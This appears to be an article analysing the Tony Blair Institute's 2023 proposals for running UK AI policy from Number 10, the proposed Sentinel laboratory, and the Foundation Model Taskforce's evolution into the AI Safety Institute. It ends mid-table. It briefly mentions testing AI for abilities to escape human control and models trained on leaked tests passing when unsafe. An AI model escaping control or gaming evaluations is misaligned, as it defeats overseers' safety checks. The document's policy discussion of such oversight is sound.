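# The Tony Blair Institute's proposal to steer UK AI strategy from Number 10

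## The February 2023 report and its science and technology unit at the centre of government

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a policy and advisory organisation, published two reports in which Tony Blair and William Hague proposed that the UK prime minister's own office should drive science and technology policy, especially on artificial intelligence (AI). Blair, a former Labour prime minister, founded the institute. Hague is a former leader of the Conservative Party. In February they called for a unit of technical experts spanning 10 Downing Street ("Number 10"), where the prime minister works, and the Cabinet Office next door. In June they focused on AI and asked that the head of the government's new AI taskforce answer to the prime minister. A later prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved AI functions into a new office at the centre of government in July 2026, according to The Stack's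 *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. It is harder to establish how much the two reports contributed to that move.

### Who controls what

A British government department, such as health or defence, has a secretary of state in charge, thousands of civil servants, and its own budget and legal powers. Number 10 has very little of this. The Institute for Government's *Cabinet Office* explains that Number 10 is technically part of the Cabinet Office but works separately from it, with a private office, a policy unit and the teams that run the prime minister's day. The Cabinet Office prepares and minutes the meetings of the Cabinet and its committees, and tries to settle disputes between departments before ministers have to. It also houses national security staff, the teams that run government-wide hiring and procurement, and any special units the current prime minister wants.

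The Treasury is the third part of the centre. It is both the finance and economics ministry, and it sets every department's budget in periodic negotiations called spending reviews.

A prime minister who wants something done mostly has to get a department to do it. One witness quoted in *Power with purpose* (2024), the report of the Institute for Government's year-long inquiry into the centre of government, said that secretaries of state "have all of the civil servants and all of the money". This works reasonably well when a policy belongs to one department. But suppose the prime minister wants hospitals to use AI tools developed in British universities. The health department is responsible for the hospitals, another department funds the research, the Cabinet Office writes the procurement rules and the Treasury has to approve the spending. The plan needs all four, and any of them can hold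 it up. The Treasury also negotiates with departments one at a time, so no department is the obvious one to ask for the money for a shared plan. Gavin Barwell, a former Downing Street chief of staff, told the inquiry that if the prime minister does not set a strategy, the Treasury will set one through its spending decisions.

### Two former opponents

Blair was prime minister from 1997 to 2007, and Hague led the opposition for the first four of those years. Hague later served as foreign secretary in a Conservative-led government. In *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On*, an article for The Times on the day the report was published, Hague and Blair (2023) wrote that they had never guessed, while fighting each other in the Commons, that they would write a joint report two decades later. In a summary for an online forum, Tom Westgarth, who worked on the report, compared the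 pairing to Barack Obama and Mitt Romney making a joint statement.

Blair and Hague signed the report together partly because research programmes outlast governments, and they wanted an agenda that both main parties would keep through a change of power. They could already point to some agreement between the parties. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, had just created a science department, and Labour was promising large investments in green technology. But neither Blair nor Hague still led his party, so their agreement did not commit the current leaders.

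*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) covers much more than AI and the machinery of government. It also makes recommendations on digital identity, pension funds, planning law, health data and university spin-off companies. Reorganising the centre of government comes first in its list of reforms because Blair and Hague thought the existing machinery would not deliver the rest.

### What they thought was wrong

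Blair and Hague mainly criticised the Treasury. They said it split research money into small pots, often for a single year at a time, and left increasingly detailed decisions to generalist officials. They called the result "policymaking by accountant", a phrase taken from recent press criticism. They also cited figures suggesting that the Treasury, which in their view controlled the national research strategy in practice, had no dedicated science and technology staff. Another complaint was the paperwork required by the wider oversight system. Every five years, the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, one of the country's most successful research institutes, had to produce a progress report, which had grown from five pages to 2,000 by 2023.

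Blair and Hague wanted the main research funders to have budgets lasting seven to ten years, with expert reviewers, some from abroad, judging the results. The Treasury's standard "value for money" tests, which they thought better suited to roads and hospitals, would largely stop applying to research. Times Higher Education put this change in its headline, *End Treasury meddling and restructure UKRI, say Blair and Hague* (2023).

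The Institute for Government, an independent think tank, reached a similar view to Blair and Hague on the imbalance between the Treasury and Number 10, but was more cautious about the remedy. Its *Treasury orthodoxy* (2024) advised governments to stop denouncing their own finance ministry and to fix short-term budgeting and the weak centre of government instead. Blair and Hague conceded that the Treasury's habits come partly from a healthy wish to control spending, and they left open whether to split the department.

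Their second complaint was a lack of expertise. They wrote that few members of Parliament know much about technology, and that the civil service neither produces specialists nor hires them quickly, since recruiting an outside expert could take six months.

James Phillips, a neuroscientist who advised Boris Johnson on science and technology, gives an example in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. Phillips joined the Number 10 policy unit in April 2020 and believes he was its first science lead. The rules at the time required every Covid test to be as accurate as a laboratory PCR test. His group argued that speed and scale mattered as much as accuracy, since testing everyone with a test that catches half of infections finds far more cases than testing a few people with a nearly perfect one. By his account, the officials in charge could not judge the argument, so they followed the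 international guidance. The policy changed in July, after Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had Phillips write a 20-page paper and put it before the government's senior scientists.

Phillips was a party to that dispute, so this account gives only one side. But the situation it describes is close to the one Blair and Hague had in mind. The account also shows how much depended on one powerful adviser taking an interest, which is an argument for a permanent unit.

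### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Blair and Hague repeatedly cited the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit led by the biotech investor Kate Bingham that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. It promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and it backed a portfolio of candidates, expecting some to fail. Bingham's team had the authority to make those decisions on expert judgement. Blair and Hague called the taskforce the greatest success of the UK's pandemic response and attributed this to its exemption from normal government processes. They lamented that no significant reform of those processes had followed.

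The Taskforce is good evidence that the ordinary rules were too slow for that job, but weaker evidence about how to run science policy in general. Bingham had one kind of product to buy, in an emergency when nobody would object to the cost, and within a year or so it was obvious whether the purchases had worked. Most research has none of these features, and Blair and Hague stressed how uncertain its results are. The comparison is strongest for projects with a definite goal and a person in charge of reaching it.

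### The "central coordinating brain"

To bring this way of working into everyday government, Blair and Hague proposed a "central coordinating brain" with staff in both Number 10 and the Cabinet Office. Number 10 would give the unit the prime minister's authority, and the Cabinet Office runs the committees through which departments reach binding decisions. They modelled it on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the US president and coordinates science policy across federal agencies. They admired that office's ability to attract people who had run research programmes.

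They gave the unit five tasks:

- It would draw up one research and development strategy for the whole government, where each department had been pursuing its own.
- It would offer posts prestigious enough to bring leading scientists and technologists into government, to advise the prime minister and Cabinet directly.
- It would devise disruptive policy proposals. Blair and Hague thought that bold changes rarely come out of consultations with existing interests and need radical thinkers close to power.
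- It would run the business of the National Science and Technology Council, the Cabinet committee for the subject, including its agendas.
- It would use Number 10's influence to clear obstacles for the people running programmes in departments, as Number 10 had done for Bingham.

The report also proposed that expert judgement, exercised through the unit, should guide research investment in place of much of the Treasury's appraisal process. This would have made the unit much more than an advisory office. Blair and Hague suggested only that some Treasury functions could move over time, either to the unit or to the science department, so Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* overstated the proposal when it described the unit as "displacing the Treasury".

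The last of the five tasks carries the most risk. The Institute for Government found that Number 10 lacks capacity but compulsively meddles in detail, and that policies made there without departmental officials tend to go wrong. Its example was "Network North", Sunak's 2023 package of transport schemes. Number 10 kept the work from the department's officials, and the plan had serious flaws, including reduced passenger capacity on some popular routes. A unit authorised to unblock programmes could easily end up running them. Blair and Hague's safeguard was to have the unit empower the people leading programmes in departments. This is sensible, but it relies on Number 10 showing restraint, which it has not often done.

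### The department it was meant to work with

The report did not argue that Number 10 should replace a science department. Sunak had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023, fifteen days before the report was published. The UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) set out its remit. DSIT combined the science side of the old business department with the digital side of the old culture department, and took charge of public research funding, digital infrastructure and the regulation of AI.

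Blair and Hague called the creation of DSIT "a very welcome step". The published report cannot have prompted it, and they did not claim that it had. They argued that DSIT could not do the job alone, because many of the levers lay in other departments and it did not sit at the heart of government. They expected the central unit to work closely with DSIT, much as an adviser shared between two ministers would, and they wanted DSIT to have more freedom to hire technical staff. Nothing in the February report supports the 2026 decision to break up the department.

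### The push that stalled

Blair and Hague noted that a push to create such a unit in 2021 "appears to have stalled". They did not name it, but they were evidently referring to two bodies that Boris Johnson announced in June 2021. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Prime Minister's plans to make the UK a global science superpower* (2021) records that the plan was for a National Science and Technology Council, chaired by the prime minister, and an Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office under Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser.

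On paper, this already covered a good part of what Blair and Hague wanted. Vallance (2022), in *UK's quest to be a global science superpower*, wrote that the office would act as the council's secretariat, develop strategic options and track the results of its decisions. He also acknowledged that the office's role was limited, because departments owned most areas of science and technology and would continue to lead them while the office coordinated their work.

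A House of Lords committee found that by August 2022 the council had met only three times and the office had published nothing of substance, as Research Professional News reported in *Otherwise "science superpower" will remain "just an empty slogan", warns Lords report*. In the UK Parliament's notice *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks "science superpower" becoming an empty slogan* (2022), the committee warned that without clearer remits the two bodies would become another layer of bureaucracy, and urged the next prime minister to chair the council regularly. The council was meant to give science its own voice at the centre, but when the government re-established it that October, the Chancellor of the Exchequer became its chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *New National Science and Technology Council established*.

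This history partly supports the 2023 proposal and partly counts against it. The earlier office sat in the Cabinet Office and had no explicit mandate to clear obstacles, whereas Blair and Hague's version would have had a presence in Number 10 and more outside talent. But the 2021 bodies had a prime minister's public backing and a well-known scientist in charge, and they still faded within about a year. Blair and Hague made the prime minister's "full and active engagement" a condition of the scheme, but a new unit could only help organise that engagement and could not guarantee it.

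### Executive ministers and a British AI system

Blair and Hague also proposed to address the shortage of expertise among ministers by creating "executive ministers", experts who would run programmes directly, as Bingham had run the Taskforce. By convention, British ministers sit in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, so a prime minister who wants to appoint an outsider usually has to make that person a peer. Executive ministers would answer to Parliament in the normal way but skip the usual Lords appointment process. The idea takes up only a few lines, and Blair and Hague did not explain whether such a minister would sit in either House or, if not, how Parliament would question them.

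The AI recommendation was more ambitious. Blair and Hague wanted the government to develop "sovereign" general-purpose AI systems, meaning ones under British control. ChatGPT was then less than three months old. They expected that public services and the economy would come to rely on systems like it, and thought it a national security risk to depend entirely on outside suppliers. The government would begin by buying from a consortium of domestic firms. At the same time, it would start an elite public research effort modelled on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns, so that the state had its own expertise and technology.

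Blair and Hague thought there might be only a few months in which policy could still help British firms and the public sector catch up. Judging by their own figures, that would have been hard. Leading companies were spending billions of dollars on such systems, while the UK had 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Italy or Finland. Blair and Hague asked for more public computing power, part of it reserved for building British language models, but did not say how much the sovereign AI programme would cost.

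The February report gave less space to safety, which it covered in its closing pages on international policy. Blair and Hague warned of a "race to the bottom" in which AI advances faster than anyone's ability to control it. They proposed that Britain lead a multinational research effort on safe AI, along the lines of the CERN physics laboratory, and that governments monitor the computing power used to train advanced models.

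## The June 2023 report and the taskforce's direct line to the prime minister

On 13 June 2023, less than four months after the February report, Blair and Hague published a second one, *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, and the government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are large AI systems that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

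Blair and Hague welcomed the taskforce but thought the government was still doing far too little. They estimated that the state spent £200 million to £300 million a year on AI, just over 1 per cent of its research budget. On current plans, public computing power in 2026 would roughly match what OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, and many users would have to share it. They wanted 30,000 AI chips for researchers, ten times as many as the government had proposed, and new money on the scale of the HS2 high-speed railway.

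The February report had treated AI as one technology among several. In June, Blair and Hague wanted it to be the government's core priority for decades, and they redesigned their proposed central unit to match. The unit had been meant to span Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, but it was now a joint policy and delivery team between Number 10 and DSIT, whose founding members would work mainly on AI. They presented this as a continuation of the earlier idea and did not explain the switch. The new design would have given the team more means to deliver, because DSIT controlled research funding and already housed the taskforce. But the team would have lost the Cabinet Office's leverage over other departments, and would have depended on the prime minister's influence outside DSIT's own remit.

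Blair and Hague thought forecasts of AI progress too unreliable to plan around, so they wanted DSIT's existing Office for Artificial Intelligence to work through several possible scenarios with every department and to poll outside experts regularly. They also warned against long contracts that save money by giving up flexibility.

### Had the official advisers missed it?

Blair and Hague based much of their case for reform on the poor advice they said the government had received. By their account, its advisory bodies had overlooked the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and its use in large language models until ChatGPT was headline news. They also said that the latest AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) barely mentioned language models or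 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Neural networks had been out of favour in Britain until about a decade earlier, which Blair and Hague thought had left many senior academics far from the current frontier of research.

James Phillips, the former Number 10 adviser who had fought officials over Covid testing, was one of the report's four staff authors, and its complaint resembles his earlier one. Another of the four, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said in The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI*, "Existing institutional approaches to AI are not working."

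The surviving documents support only part of this. The main official advisory body was the AI Council, an independent committee that the government set up in 2019. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023), a briefing by a group of its members, records that the Council sent ministers a memo on large language models in December 2022, urging rapid action to build national capability. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November, so the Council reacted quickly but did not anticipate the change, which fits what Blair and Hague said. The memo also came about three months before the government announced its taskforce in March.

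The June 2023 report was less fair about AGI. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, says in a passage on long-term safety that the government takes the risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It tasked the Office for AI with coordinating the assessment of such risks across government. The passage is short, but someone in government had evidently thought about the subject more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

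### Dissolving the AI Council

Blair and Hague recommended dissolving the AI Council and prioritising "meaningful input from leading global tech companies", because those companies employed most of the people who understood the newest systems. They also wanted ministers to hear from younger researchers.

The Council already had some of this input. In the minutes of its April meeting, the AI Council (2023) listed Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind and Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty among its members, along with academics, research funders and people from other businesses. Ibrahim sent apologies for both that meeting and the next, so membership did not guarantee much contact. Warner is named in the June report's acknowledgements, so Blair and Hague had consulted at least one member of the Council they wanted to abolish.

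The Council met for the last time on 21 June, eight days after the report came out. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), DSIT officials presented a plan to consult individual experts as needed, on AI and other technologies, and to invite Council members to be among them. When the UK government announced the change in July, it explained that the members' terms were ending. Eight days is very little time to design a new advisory system and clear it with ministers, so the decision probably came before the report. The replacement was also looser and broader than the company channel Blair and Hague had in mind.

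This kind of change makes advice to the government less transparent. Outsiders can see who attended a committee's meetings and roughly what they discussed, but are unlikely to find out about a phone call to a single expert. The government later disbanded the advisory board of another body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and turned to a pool of experts there too. One former member told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the board had kept minutes and worked transparently.

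### How the taskforce would work

At the Council's April meeting, the head of the Foundation Model Taskforce was DSIT's Head of Digital Regulation, an official in an ordinary department. Blair and Hague wanted the taskforce to be more like Kate Bingham's vaccine unit, with a lead who reported directly to the prime minister. Times Higher Education's article on the report described the taskforce as already reporting to the prime minister, so this recommendation may have been a smaller change than it appeared.

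The taskforce would begin with an exploratory phase, when it would look for areas where it could add the most value and could already make investments. It would then choose its focus areas and put them to the prime minister for approval. It would pursue the approved areas in the more directed style of the Vaccine Taskforce, while reserving part of its budget to keep exploring. Its two objectives throughout would be to drive the creation of safe, democratic AI and to get the technology researched and used for the public good.

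The lead would recruit a new team rather than simply inherit existing units. The government would give the team the same legal freedoms the Vaccine Taskforce had, by legislation if necessary, so that it could build infrastructure quickly. The team's spending would also be exempt from the Treasury's usual business cases, which Blair and Hague criticised for requiring researchers to know in advance what they would discover. They asked for an urgent review of the £100 million budget because it was less than a tenth of what DeepMind spent in a year. They could not yet say what the money would buy, but their suggestions included recruitment schemes, laboratories, AI tools for public services and semiconductors.

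Blair and Hague acknowledged that the comparison with vaccines had limits. Both jobs required speed, preparation for an uncertain future and close work with companies. But Bingham had a clear instruction to procure vaccines as soon as possible, while the AI team would first have to define its problem. If ministers fixed the mission too early, they would build their current assumptions into it. Bingham had also dealt mostly with laboratories and drug companies, and the AI team would need to work with much more of Whitehall.

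These differences weaken the case for copying the exemptions. The AI taskforce would have spent public money with similar freedoms before deciding its purpose. The main check on it would have been the prime minister's approval of its focus areas.

Shielding the team from Whitehall also makes it harder for the team to work with Whitehall departments, which would still have their own rules on data, safety and purchasing. Blair and Hague called working with them "a challenge" but did not say how to manage it. The joint Number 10 and DSIT team could have helped, but Blair and Hague did not give it that task.

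### Authority and expertise

A direct line to the prime minister mainly gives the taskforce authority, because its head can appeal to the prime minister when a department is reluctant. It does not help the prime minister judge whether the taskforce has picked the right focus areas.

Two days after the report was published, the journalist Tim Smith (2023), in *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, asked Blair about two of its ideas. He asked how to stop AI tutors from giving children false information, and how companies could label deepfakes when users can edit the labels out. Blair was not sure of either answer, and on the tutors he suggested putting "the changemakers and the policymakers in a deep conversation together". A prime minister who was enthusiastic about AI but had no technical background would face much the same difficulty when asked to approve the taskforce's plans.

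The expertise was to come from other measures. The taskforce could hire its own specialists, and the joint team would put technical advisers in regular contact with the prime minister. Blair and Hague also proposed a "tour-of-duty" programme, borrowed from the United States, in which AI experts and executives would spend a year working in government and senior officials would do the same in AI companies.

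The direct line might still help indirectly, because a researcher with good offers from industry may be more willing to take a government job that comes with access to the prime minister. But that attraction lasts only while the prime minister stays interested, as the fate of Boris Johnson's science bodies showed.

### Advice from the companies

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to share the interests or outlook of the industry they oversee. The June proposals risked this because the same few companies would supply the government with advice, temporary staff and the AI systems it needed to examine.

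Blair and Hague wrote that competition keeps private companies from making safety the priority, and that firms controlling advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. They proposed a code of conduct for the tours of duty to limit capture, but insisted that it should not be onerous: "Months-long processes and extensive paperwork trails are the enemy."

They did not say what the code would contain. It would have to specify, for example, whether a visiting executive could keep shares in an AI company or work on rules that affected it. Even under a strict code, someone who expects to return to an employer within a year has a reason not to upset that employer.

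A parliamentary committee took up the issue in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). It called the risk of capture "real and growing". The committee wanted government to keep using outside experts, but with stronger safeguards:

- Officials would have their draft policies attacked by people whose job was to find the flaws, and would seek criticism from outside.
- They would measure how new standards affected competition.
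- They would publish proposed technical standards for consultation.
- They would get more technical training, so that they relied less on outsiders.

The committee also looked at Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. Hogarth and his investment platform had invested substantial sums in AI businesses, and DSIT announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or related safety tools. The committee found no suggestion of a link between these investments and his appointment or later changes in policy. But it objected that the public had little information about the safeguards and no deadline for the government to confirm that they were complete.

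In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs* reported the government's answer that people joining the research unit of the AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor, had to declare any conflicts of interest, which the department then managed. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, replied that safeguards needed "to go beyond declaring interests".

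Stowell's point also applies to the 2023 proposal. A declaration of interests can reveal a shareholding but not a habit of seeing AI the way the leading companies do. Excluding the companies would not solve this either, because officials without expertise have to take the companies' word for what their systems can do. The Lords' safeguards are a better answer than a short code of conduct because they expose company advice to people with different interests. The AI Council had done a little of this by bringing academics, public funders and companies into the same meeting and publishing the minutes.

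### Sentinel

Blair and Hague hoped to reduce this dependence in the longer run by giving the state its own experts. They proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test advanced AI and work out how to control it.

One of Sentinel's aims was to develop methods for examining AI systems and containing dangerous ones, while also devising regulation. It would keep some of its tests secret, because developers might otherwise train new models on them, and an unsafe model could then pass.

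Another of Sentinel's proposed aims was to keep Britain and its partners' understanding of AI close to the cutting edge, and to advise them. It might, for example, judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help coordinate a slowdown.

It would also support a wider range of research, especially into algorithms whose workings people can interpret. Blair and Hague thought companies were focusing too much on large language models because these were the easiest to sell.

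They specified that Sentinel should assess and understand the frontier of AI capabilities, but not push it forward without improvements in safety. This was a change of emphasis from February, when they had wanted the state to start building its own general-purpose AI systems. The restriction would have been hard to follow in practice, because they hoped that the new interpretable algorithms could match existing models if scaled up, and a laboratory that achieved this would have advanced capabilities as well as safety.

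Blair and Hague set four conditions, which they called "red lines", and expected Sentinel to fail if the government crossed them:

- It would need enough money to work at the cutting edge, and the freedom to form partnerships with companies quickly.
- It would need freedom of action like that of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a new public research funder with unusual legal independence, and the ability to recruit top technical staff.
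- A technical expert would have to lead it, such as the head of a leading company's laboratory.
- It would need strong information security, to stop dangerous models from leaking and to contain dangerous systems.

The June 2023 report used DeepMind's budget as a benchmark for Sentinel's funding. That budget was about £1 billion a year before DeepMind merged with Google's other AI work, three to five times the report's estimate of the government's total AI spending. The report did not propose a specific budget for Sentinel, but said it would be better not to fund it at all than to fund it too thinly to matter globally. The benchmark may be too high for a testing laboratory, since DeepMind's budget also paid for developing new systems. It is more realistic for salaries, because Sentinel would have been competing for the same researchers.

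Blair and Hague also argued that AI regulation was inseparable from AI research: "regulation is research; research is regulation". Engineers can test a bridge against well-understood laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a large AI model will do, and researchers keep finding new abilities in models already in use. A regulator that kept the same tests for years would soon be checking for the wrong things. This is a strong argument for putting researchers close to the regulator, but a weaker one for having a single organisation do both, since the people who design a test may be slow to admit that it does not work.

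Within five years, Sentinel was to become the "brain" of an international regulator that would operate much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Companies would at first share the code and other details of their models voluntarily. Later, international law might require them to share this information, and they might have to pass Sentinel's evaluations before selling their most capable models to member governments. Britain would launch the laboratory alone and invite other countries to join, without charging them a premium or using membership as leverage.

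The nuclear agency, however, rests on treaties that many states have signed, while Sentinel would have started as a British laboratory with no power over companies abroad. As long as it relied on those companies to hand over their models voluntarily, it would have had a reason to stay on good terms with them. Hiring a leader from one of them could have made this worse, so Sentinel would have needed protection from capture too.

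### The Alan Turing Institute's reply

Blair and Hague wanted to pay for Sentinel partly by winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, which they said had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They argued that a lack of money did not fully explain this failure, because Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, an open-source group, had achieved a great deal on small budgets. The Turing would keep its work on digital twins, detailed computer models of real objects or systems.

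Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, told Times Higher Education that the Tony Blair Institute had not consulted widely and called its comments about the Turing "ill-informed". He said the Turing's job was to apply data science and AI to national and global problems and bring together expertise from across the country. Smith thought the government needed a trusted adviser on AI and should invest significantly in research to support that work.

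Smith's complaint about consultation has some basis. The report's acknowledgements name three people from DeepMind, two from Faculty and several from universities and policy institutes, but list nobody as being from the Turing. On the main charge, Blair and Hague judged the Turing as a frontier laboratory, while Smith defended it as an applied institute and a meeting point for researchers. The Turing could have been good at those roles and still have left the government without people who understood the newest models.

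The government did not wind down the Turing's AI work, but it later pressed the institute to change direction. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that the institute had agreed to do more on defence and national security, after staff alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had threatened its funding. Jean Innes, chief executive since 2023, announced her departure the following month, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025).

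An independent review for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, then found clear evidence of scientific excellence at the Turing but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* called for a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and for a plan by September 2026. These findings support the view that the Turing needed reform, but the reviewers wanted to keep it as a national AI institute with a narrower purpose.

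## The Foundation Model Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute: what the reports influenced

The June 2023 report asked for the taskforce's lead to answer directly to the prime minister, but ministers had promised almost exactly that seven weeks earlier. They announced on 24 April that the taskforce would "report directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary", in a press release titled *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. They had also decided to model it on the Vaccine Taskforce and appoint an expert chair, whom they expected to name that summer.

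On 18 June, five days after the report came out, ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, the technology investor whose shareholdings later concerned the House of Lords, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* kept the April arrangement, under which the chair reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Blair and Hague had mentioned only the prime minister. If their report had changed the policy, the technology secretary would probably have been dropped from the reporting line. The timing also makes it less likely that the report influenced the appointment, because the search for a chair was under way in April and five days was a short time to choose Hogarth and get his agreement to sell certain investments, which he had given by 18 June.

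The recommendation was still worth making. In April a DSIT official was running the taskforce, and a promise of access to Number 10 can easily lapse. Blair and Hague, both former party leaders, may have made it a little harder to drop by repeating it in public. But there is no sign that ministers were wavering, and the two men described their report as a call to speed up and scale up initiatives the government had already announced.

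### What the line to the prime minister was worth

In its first progress report, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was part of DSIT. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, was responsible for the taskforce's spending, and the Treasury applied the same controls to it as to other departmental spending.

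This was nearly the opposite of the exemptions Blair and Hague had asked for. Ministers had promised the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority" when they appointed Hogarth, but they did not lift the ordinary financial rules. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, added that a senior DSIT official oversaw the civil servants who worked alongside the researchers. The department controlled the budget, although Hogarth could take a problem to the prime minister.

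Number 10 also helped less formally. It released Ollie Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office, to become the taskforce's director, and its data science team helped the researchers get computing power. With his background, Ilott could presumably settle many disputes without involving Rishi Sunak. Blair and Hague had wanted Number 10 to give similar help to people running programmes, but they had proposed a permanent team, whereas this help came from Sunak's willingness to part with a senior aide.

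### From using AI to testing it

The taskforce that ministers announced in March 2023 was mainly about building and using AI. They wanted "sovereign" national capability and planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The taskforce would also help steer about £900 million from the March Budget for a new supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. Ministers talked about safety too, but largely as a way to get businesses and the public to trust and adopt the technology.

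By 18 June the taskforce's immediate priority was safety research to prepare for a global summit that the UK would host in the autumn. On 7 September the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. That month the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which kept the testing and safety research. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the taskforce's other work, on public-sector uses of AI and on strengthening British capability, stayed with the department's policy teams.

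The June report came out in the middle of this change and argued for a state laboratory, Sentinel, to test AI. But Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to be separate from the taskforce, which would pursue both safety and public benefit. The government instead turned the taskforce itself into the testing body and took public services away from it. By 18 June, ministers had also announced the summit and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models, both of which must have taken longer to arrange than the five days since the report.

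Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented Sunak in the summit preparations, explained the prime minister's reasoning to MPs on 8 November, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4. Clifford expected the models due in 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment, and nobody, including their developers, could predict what they would be able to do.

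Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, gave the same committee three reasons for creating AISI: companies were rushing products to market, they should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of testing AI was so young that it needed public money. The third reason is close to Blair and Hague's argument that AI regulation was itself a research problem, but anyone who tried to test a large language model in 2023 would soon have noticed how young the science was.

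### AISI and Sentinel compared

AISI resembled Sentinel most in its basic purpose. It was a state body with its own researchers, who tested the most capable AI systems, studied how to make them safer and advised other governments. Its first tests covered misuse (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons), effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control.

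It also hired the kind of people Blair and Hague had in mind. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that by February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In July 2023, one potential recruit had doubted that the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led a safety team at Google DeepMind, but Irving joined as a research director seven months later.

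Hogarth's main measure of progress was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. It rose from 50 in September to 150 by the second progress report (Hogarth, 2023) and 168 in January. The increase shows that the institute could recruit, but it doesn't measure the quality of its work. A better sign is that by February it had started testing companies' models before release.

The £100 million covered two financial years, and the government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed the money. AISI's annual funding was therefore less than £100 million, far below the benchmark Blair and Hague had set for Sentinel.

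AISI had no founding law and no legal independence. It stayed inside DSIT until the government broke up the department in July 2026. Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* reported that AISI then moved to the new office at the centre of government. AISI therefore did not meet two of Blair and Hague's red lines for Sentinel, on funding and freedom of action. Yet within months of its founding it was hiring from DeepMind and testing unreleased models, so those conditions were probably too strict for a testing laboratory, although they may have been right for a laboratory that also tried to invent new kinds of AI.

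The institute could not compel companies to cooperate. Nine developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release, but Clifford told MPs that the agreement was not binding and that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow". The government wanted access to models in the form the public would have, and did not ask for the full model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Clifford thought this access was enough for the planned tests. Officials would test only the chatbot if that was all a company meant to offer, but would need to test the whole model if the company meant to publish it, because outsiders could then alter it.

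Sentinel would also have begun with voluntary access, so AISI was much like its opening phase. The larger difference was that AISI had no plan for the later phases. Blair and Hague wanted possible legal compulsion and a British AI regulator that would work alongside the laboratory. AISI's founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Mian told MPs that the government saw no need for an AI bill because it had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers to deal with the risks.

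Sentinel was meant to be a single laboratory that other countries could join, but the United States announced its own safety institute shortly before the summit. By May 2024 the UK had agreed to work with the American and Canadian institutes, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). AISI also provided the secretariat for a 30-country scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. This work gave Britain some of the advisory role that Blair and Hague had wanted.

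### Recommendations and outcomes

The table sets the main June recommendations on AI government beside what happened by May 2024.

| Subject | What Blair and Hague recommended | What the government did | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The taskforce's lead reports directly to the prime minister | Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary | Weak: ministers announced this on 24 April |
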